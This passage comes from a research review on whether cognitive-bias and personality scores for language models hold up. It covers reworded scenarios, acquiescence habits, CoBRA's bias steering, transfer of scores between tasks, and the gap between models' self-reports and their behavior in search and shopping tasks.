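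### Rewording that changes the meaning

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few letters or words in each of 30 moral scenarios from earlier research so that the answer should change, whereas a paraphrase should leave it the same. For example, a person who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models, ten times each.

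The models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios and at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. People changed their ratings by an average of 2.20 points between the two versions, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of that Llama model with extra training on human answers from psychology experiments.

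In the beard scenario, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. People also approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) but disapproved when the prisoners were *rightfully* convicted (−1.35), whereas GPT-4o-mini rated the two campaigns almost the same (3.86 and 3.81).

The results show that a model can agree almost perfectly with people on familiar items and still fail to respond when their meaning changes. Schröder and colleagues go further and conclude that language models generalize from similar text rather than similar meaning. That is too broad a conclusion from four models released in 2024 or earlier, two of which did respond to many of the changes. Some scenarios were also odd, such as a person closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". The models may have treated the strange words as typing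 errors, despite instructions that they weren't.

The same check would be useful for five-option bias scores. In CoBRA's version of the Asian disease problem, an agent gets the unbiased score of 0 by calling the two programs equivalent. If the researcher changes the 400 deaths in the second program to 300, that program becomes better, and an agent that understands the question should prefer it. An agent that still calls the programs equivalent has probably learned the usual answer to this puzzle, so its original score of 0 is weak evidence that it is unbiased.

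### Habits of answering

A model may also choose an answer because of where that answer is on the scale. According to Lin, models sometimes agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. Meyer and colleagues separated such answering habits from traits in 56 models, using 29 instruments, each a questionnaire scale or task that measures one trait.

Their method depends on having items that point in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" (a *forward* item) and disagree with "I keep my cool" (a *reverse* item). A respondent who agrees out of habit will agree with both. Meyer and colleagues describe each answer as

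answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the habit, and k is 1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items. The trait pushes the two kinds of item in opposite directions and the habit pushes them in the same direction, so the averages separate the two:

θ = m + (forward average − reverse average)/2

b = (forward average + reverse average)/2 − m

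Suppose a model averages 4.0 on the forward items and 3.6 on the reverse items of a five-point anxiety scale. Its trait score is 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2 and its answering habit is 3.8 − 3 = 0.8. With only forward items, the model would have scored 4.0 for anxiety, although its trait score is close to the midpoint.

Among 20,993 people, average scores on the forward and reverse neuroticism items had a correlation of −0.82, so people who said they worried generally denied keeping their cool. Among the models, the correlation was +0.68. If ρ is this correlation, the habit of answering similarly whatever the item says accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents, or 9 percent for people and 84 percent for models.

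The habit can also make a bad test look reliable. Psychologists often use Cronbach's alpha to measure how well a test's items agree with each other, and values above about 0.8 usually count as good. The models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse items, but fell to about zero on balanced instruments. The larger the share of reverse items, the less consistent the models looked (r = −0.95), a relationship that was much weaker in people (r = −0.41). The same pattern appeared in tasks where the models chose between gambles.

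These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that habit determines 84 percent of any one model's answer. Meyer and colleagues did not test cognitive biases such as anchoring. The habit's average size was 0.23 in the ten proprietary models and 0.48 in the open ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. Some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement, so researchers can't correct for the habit by subtracting the same amount from every model.

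CoBRA's Milgram and Asch prompts are vulnerable to answering habits because complete agreement always earns 4 points, as in a questionnaire with only forward-scored items. Randomizing the order of the answers corrects for a preference for the first position, but not for a preference for the words "completely agree".

A researcher could fix this by writing half of the prompts so that agreement is the unbiased answer, for example by asking the agent how strongly it agrees that the authority is wrong. Suppose an agent agrees fairly strongly with both kinds of prompt, averaging 3.2 on the existing ones and 2.8 on the reversed ones. The reversed prompts then count as 4 − 2.8 = 1.2, and the balanced score is (3.2 + 1.2)/2 = 2.2. The habit of agreeing had added a full point to the original score. Subtracting a control condition also helps, because a habit that is equally strong in both conditions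 cancels out.

### A single score or a profile

Researchers disagree about whether to summarize all this in one number. Bose planned a "Psychological Replication Score" that would have combined each effect's direction with how closely its size matched the human effect. After seeing the results, Bose dropped the score and instead reports a *replication profile* for each effect, which gives its direction, its size relative to the human effect, and how both depend on the label and the content.

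The anchoring results are a strong reason to report the full profile of scores, because the averages alone would make the model look remarkably human. The four anchoring indices for gpt-oss-120B without a persona are 0.00, 0.00, 0.95 and 1.01. Their average is 0.49, exactly the human figure, but the model either ignored the anchor or repeated it, whereas people on average move about halfway towards it. The model's average for conformity is 31 percent, not far from the human 37 percent, although it never conformed in the blind condition.

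Wu and colleagues found that a model can match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another, even when both come from the same paper, which also counts against a single score.

The case for a score is that people have to make comparisons. Someone choosing among ten models and four personas can't easily rank forty profiles, and a tool such as CoBRA needs a target number when it adjusts an agent. Liu and colleagues point out that replication research normally puts very different experiments on one scale. The Reproducibility Project, which repeated about 100 psychology studies, summarized them with a single correlation between the original and the new effects. Liu and colleagues also left out each study in turn to check whether their own measure of agreement on effect sizes depended on any one of them, and it stayed between 0.160 and 0.195.

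A score whose formula is fixed in advance also limits the researcher's freedom. A profile leaves more freedom because it is partly a verbal description, and the researcher decides which contrasts to emphasize. Bose published the abandoned scoring rule, so readers can see what changed, but decided to drop it after the data were collected.

The two sides are closer than they seem, since Liu and colleagues report two scores rather than one, and Bose's profiles consist mostly of ordinary indices, one for each condition. They mainly disagree about which numbers it makes sense to average. Averaging over wordings that should mean the same thing reduces error, but averaging over named and blind conditions mixes an agent's ordinary behavior with its behavior when it can identify what the experimenter is looking for.

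The score from the blind condition with new content, reported with its refusal rate, is the most relevant evidence for whether a model has a stable tendency. In that condition, gpt-oss-120B showed no conformity, almost no framing effect, no sunk cost effect, and an anchoring index of 0.95, which may not reflect a bias.

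## Whether a score carries over to other tasks

Researchers usually give an agent the Asian disease problem to learn how it will behave in other tasks, such as advising a patient, playing a person in a simulation or deciding how to spend a budget. The score helps with this only if it predicts behavior outside the test, even when the test is blind and uses new content.

### What would show that a score carries over

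The most direct evidence would come from scoring agents on a classic experiment, then measuring the same bias in the same agents on a task with a different format, such as writing advice or searching for information. Researchers could then check whether the agents with higher scores on the first task are also more biased on the second. If the order matches, someone choosing between two models can use the score to pick the less biased one. A researcher who simulates people also needs the size of the effect to carry over.

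Such a test needs many agents. If ten models give a correlation of 0.5 between the two tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.86, so the score on one task could predict the score on the other very well or not at all. With 50 models, the interval narrows to between 0.26 and 0.68. Models from the same company often behave alike, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

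Malberg and colleagues tested some of the same models as Knipper and colleagues, which allows a rough check of whether a score carries over to other tasks. The result is discouraging, because the models that looked more biased in one battery of tests did not look more biased in the other, though the two batteries cover different sets of biases.

In CoBRA, Liu and colleagues deliberately change the strength of an agent's bias and check whether the change also appears in a different experiment.

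### How CoBRA sets an agent's score

CoBRA brings an agent to a target score by adjusting a number called the *control coefficient* (λ) between measurements. For example, if the target is 2.6, and coefficients of 0.2 and 0.4 gave scores of 2.2 and 3.0, the next coefficient to try would be 0.3. The agent then enters the simulation with the final coefficient.

The simplest way to apply the coefficient is a numerical instruction in the prompt. It tells the model to pretend that it has, say, authority bias at a level of L percent, where 0 means never trusting authority figures and 100 means always trusting them. The level is

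L = 100 × λ

Liu and colleagues use numbers because models interpret words such as "very" and "moderately" inconsistently. This method also works on closed models, since it changes only the prompt.

A second method changes the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. Liu and colleagues run the same scenarios with an instruction to show the bias, with an instruction not to show it, and with no instruction. Subtracting the activations from each other removes what the versions have in common, and the main pattern in the remaining differences gives a direction, v. The version without an instruction matters because a model trained for safety may refuse to "always trust authority figures", and the direction could then represent refusal instead of bias. While the agent answers, CoBRA shifts the activations h in 15 of the model's layers:

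h′ = h + λv

In a variant called projection control, the size of the shift also depends on how strongly the activations already point along v, so the shift is small for prompts unrelated to the bias.

The third method changes the model's *weights*, the values it learned in training. Liu and colleagues train one copy of the model on biased answers and another on answers that resist the bias. They then add a multiple of the difference between the copies to the original weights θ:

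θ′ = θ + λ(θ_biased − θ_resistant)

Across four open models and all eight experiments, the numerical instruction moved scores over the widest range, 2.57 points on average, compared with 1.84 to 2.10 for the other methods. But it moved them in bigger jumps, so it is less suitable for reaching an exact target score.

Steering worked poorly on Wason's card puzzle. If every increase in λ raised the score, as intended, the rank correlation between the two would be 1. With projection control, the correlation averaged only 0.43 across the four models, with a standard deviation of 0.94. With a spread that large, the correlation must have been negative in at least one model, meaning that turning up the bias tended to lower that model's score.

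### Tests on steered agents

Liu and colleagues first tested whether steering makes different models behave alike. They used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families. For each bias, they set the coefficient using one experiment and compared the models' answers on the other. The average difference between models was 0.043 with CoBRA and 0.187 without it, a reduction of 77 percent. The comparison group without CoBRA included untouched models and models told to pretend that they had the bias "completely". The steered models therefore agree with each other more, but a score of 2.6 on the first experiment may not become 2.6 on the second, since all four could miss by the same amount.

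The temperature test used only Mistral 7B and the Milgram prompts. Liu and colleagues compared ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and found all 45 pairs equivalent within a margin of 0.5 points. The largest average difference was 0.07 points with projection control and 0.12 with the numerical instruction. Opposite changes could cancel out in these averages, which cover the whole range of coefficients, because a higher temperature tends to raise low scores and lower high ones. However, the plotted curves lie close together throughout, so probably little cancelled out.

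When Liu and colleagues steered Mistral's activations, it also behaved similarly whether it answered immediately or wrote a short rationale first. With the numerical instruction, the two modes were equivalent at all eight settings on the Milgram prompts but at none of the eight on the Stanford prison prompts, where the difference reached 0.68 points. The evidence for activation steering is slightly weaker than the reported 100 percent equivalence suggests, because the largest differences listed include 0.56 and 0.60 points, and a single setting with a difference that large could not pass a test with a margin of 0.5. The rationale was also limited to 128 tokens, two or three sentences, far less than a current reasoning model writes.

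The most direct test of transfer used the two framing experiments. Liu and colleagues varied the coefficient over 80 levels with ten personas and recorded each agent's scores on the insurance prompts and the Asian disease prompts. The average rank correlation between the two scores was 0.965 when they added the direction uniformly and 0.998 when they used projection control. At a given coefficient, different personas had nearly the same score on the disease prompts.

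### Why steered agents can't settle the question

These correlations compare an agent with stronger and weaker versions of itself. They don't show whether agents that nobody has steered rank alike on both experiments. The following invented example has two agents for which steering works perfectly:

| Coefficient | Agent A, insurance | Agent A, disease | Agent B, insurance | Agent B, disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
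| 0 (unsteered) | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Within each agent, the rank correlation between scores on the two experiments is 1. But without steering, B is more biased than A on the insurance prompts and less biased on the disease prompts, so neither score predicts the other. If a researcher steered both agents to an insurance score of 2.0, A's disease score would be 3.5 and B's would be 1.5. The similar scores across personas are evidence against such a large mismatch within one model, but those scores also come from steered agents.

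The nearly identical answer options in the two framing experiments are another reason for caution.

Steering can also affect a model's other abilities. Huang and colleagues used a similar method to reduce biases in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and cut the share of biased responses by 26 to 32 percent. They then tested both models on 25 measures of other abilities. Llama's results hardly changed, but steering against judgment biases lowered Qwen's by up to 19 percentage points. If a steered agent behaves differently in a new task, the difference may therefore be a side effect of the steering.

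### The emotional contagion simulation

Liu and colleagues also tried steered agents on a task without answer options. They based it on an experiment in which Facebook altered users' news feeds for a week, and users who saw more negative posts wrote more negative posts. In the simulation, language models wrote 1,000 negative posts. Each agent saw 0 to 15 of them, then wrote its own post. A separate program rated how positive or negative that post was.

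Liu and colleagues gave five agents bandwagon scores from 2.55 to 3.13 by shifting their activations. They found that the higher an agent's score, the more strongly negative posts affected its writing. They also tested four agents described in words as having "no", "little", "some" or "much" bandwagon effect, but those agents' results overlapped and followed no stable order.

This is better evidence of transfer than the framing correlations, because writing a post is very different from choosing one of five answers. But it doesn't establish that the agents were following a majority. Every post from the corpus was negative, so an agent would also write negative posts if it had simply become gloomier or more sensitive to any text in its prompt.

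Comparing changes in ratings instead of levels separates how susceptible an agent is from how gloomy it is. Suppose one agent's rating falls from 0.2 with no negative posts in its feed to −0.4 with 15, and another's falls from 0 to −0.6. The second agent writes gloomier posts in both conditions, but the two are equally susceptible because both ratings fell by 0.6.

A mixed feed, with five negative posts and ten cheerful ones, would be a stronger test. An agent that follows the majority should become more cheerful, while one that has become gloomier in general should not. Researchers could also steer some agents along the direction for a different bias, such as framing. If those agents reacted to the feed in the same way, the effect would have little to do with the bandwagon score.

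### What models report and what they do

Much of the evidence on unsteered models comes from personality research. This research is relevant because most of CoBRA's prompts are questions about what the agent thinks or would do, which Liu and colleagues themselves class as self-report.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to 12 models and then observed them in tasks. In one task, the model decided how many cards to turn over when some carried penalties. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw a user disagree. Only about 24 percent of the links between a reported trait and behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. An instruction to be agreeable greatly raised the models' self-reported agreeableness but had little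 or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user.

Broad traits predict behavior only weakly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so this was a hard test to pass. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the same group (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked about the specific task, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully. They tested 11 models and correlated each model's answers with its own behavior across 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire versions. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 on three of the four tasks, similar to the figure for people on task-specific questions.

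Most of this agreement disappeared when the task came in a new conversation. The correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for giving in to others, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation overall. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model tends to adopt whatever policy the questionnaire has just asked about, so the questions had partly caused the behavior they seemed to predict. These results don't rule out lasting differences between models, because they compare each model only with itself under different settings.

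Comparisons between models aren't much more encouraging. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire items into everyday dilemmas and had 25 models write advice. All 25 rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the dilemmas on which people disagreed. That contrast depends on treating the middle of a seven-point scale as equivalent to half of the dilemmas, which is debatable. More tellingly, the models' order on the questionnaire often failed to match their order in the advice. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) replaces human traits with traits derived from how models behave, and still finds a gap between self-report and behavior for every trait except verbosity.

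Tests of social bias show a similar difference between describing a prejudice and acting on it. *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026) reports a clear bias in all five leading models on questions about social consensus. But in 56 decision scenarios, the confidence intervals for 10 of 11 models included zero. A model can describe a prejudice without acting on it, so the two tasks may not measure the same thing. Some biases may not carry over even between decision tasks. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) took three biases that had each appeared in only one of three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions) and tested them in the other two. Two of them, about writing formality and Spanish fluency, were probably specific to one task or model.

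In forced-choice tests such as the original framing problem, the agent makes a decision instead of describing itself, so these tests may predict behavior better than questionnaires do. But the decision is still hypothetical, and the agent makes it in one step.

### Agents that search for evidence

The most detailed test of classic biases in multi-step work is recent. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models a search tool, a reader for opening documents, and questions about invented people and events. They tested three biases:

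- For anchoring, the first page of results contained a document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and only their order changed.
- For sunk cost, the agent's history already contained ten steps of fruitless searching, or ten neutral steps of about the same length.
- For confirmation bias, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, or suggested nothing.

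The table gives the effects in percentage points for nine of the models. A positive number means more wrong answers in the anchoring columns, less switching to a productive search in the sunk cost column, and lower accuracy in the last column.

| Model | Anchoring, while searching | Anchoring, all evidence in the prompt | Sunk cost | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
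| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 7.5 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 21.5 |

(The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, failed to respond too often for a reliable comparison.)

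The two anchoring columns show a weakness of tests that consist of a single prompt. When the prompt contained all the evidence, the order had no detectable effect on any of these models except Qwen3-Next. When the models had to search for the evidence, the effect ranged from 7.6 to 66 points. A single-prompt score that is close to zero for almost every model can't predict which of them will be biased while searching. Xiao and Yu caution that the two conditions differ in more than the searching, since the searching agents first saw only short extracts and had just three tool calls. GLM-5's low figure is also misleading, because the model declined to choose an answer in 89 percent of trials.

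Models that scored high on one bias didn't consistently score high on the others. Across these nine models, anchoring while searching has a rank correlation of about 0.6 with confirmation bias and −0.5 with sunk cost. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

Agents with the same bias also went wrong at different points. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials in which it opened the right document, but in 43 percent of the trials in which it didn't. MiniMax gave the wrong answer in 66 percent of trials even after opening the right document. A wrong suggestion from the user hardly changed how often Claude Haiku 4.5 opened the opposing evidence, but it lowered the model's accuracy by 15 points. CoBRA's biased information prompts would miss this kind of failure.

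Some of these effects may not be the human biases they are named after. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive search in 87 percent of trials after a neutral history and in 23.5 percent after a fruitless one. Research on people has linked sunk cost to personal responsibility for the failing plan, but describing the earlier work as someone else's made no detectable difference in any model. The agent may instead have been continuing the pattern in its history.

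So models can have these problems even when they do well on the textbook versions. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic cognitive tests.

### Agents that shop, invest and bargain

A few other studies involve money. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes experiments with shopping agents. According to *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), changing the prices, ratings, order and persuasive messages in these experiments produced large and predictable shifts in what the agents chose. Reacting to price or ratings is usually sensible, so only some of those shifts suggest a bias. *A Cue's Hidden Price* also mentions simulated bargaining in which seller agents told to use anchoring obtained higher prices. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) uses two-stage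 stories to study whether models put more money into a failing investment.

Agents can also differ from people in how long they stick with a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a fishing game in which people keep pursuing a goal long after a better one is available. Most models differed from people in their average persistence and in how much it varied.

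There is very little evidence on whether a score carries over to other tasks, and even less from tasks with real money at stake. Xiao and Yu's agents had nothing to gain or lose, and the bargaining was simulated. Xiao and Yu also didn't test their models on a battery of classic experiments, so their results can't show whether MiniMax would have stood out for anchoring on such a battery, or Qwen3-Next for sunk cost. Researchers could test this by running a battery on several dozen unsteered models and then giving the same models a search task like Xiao and Yu's.
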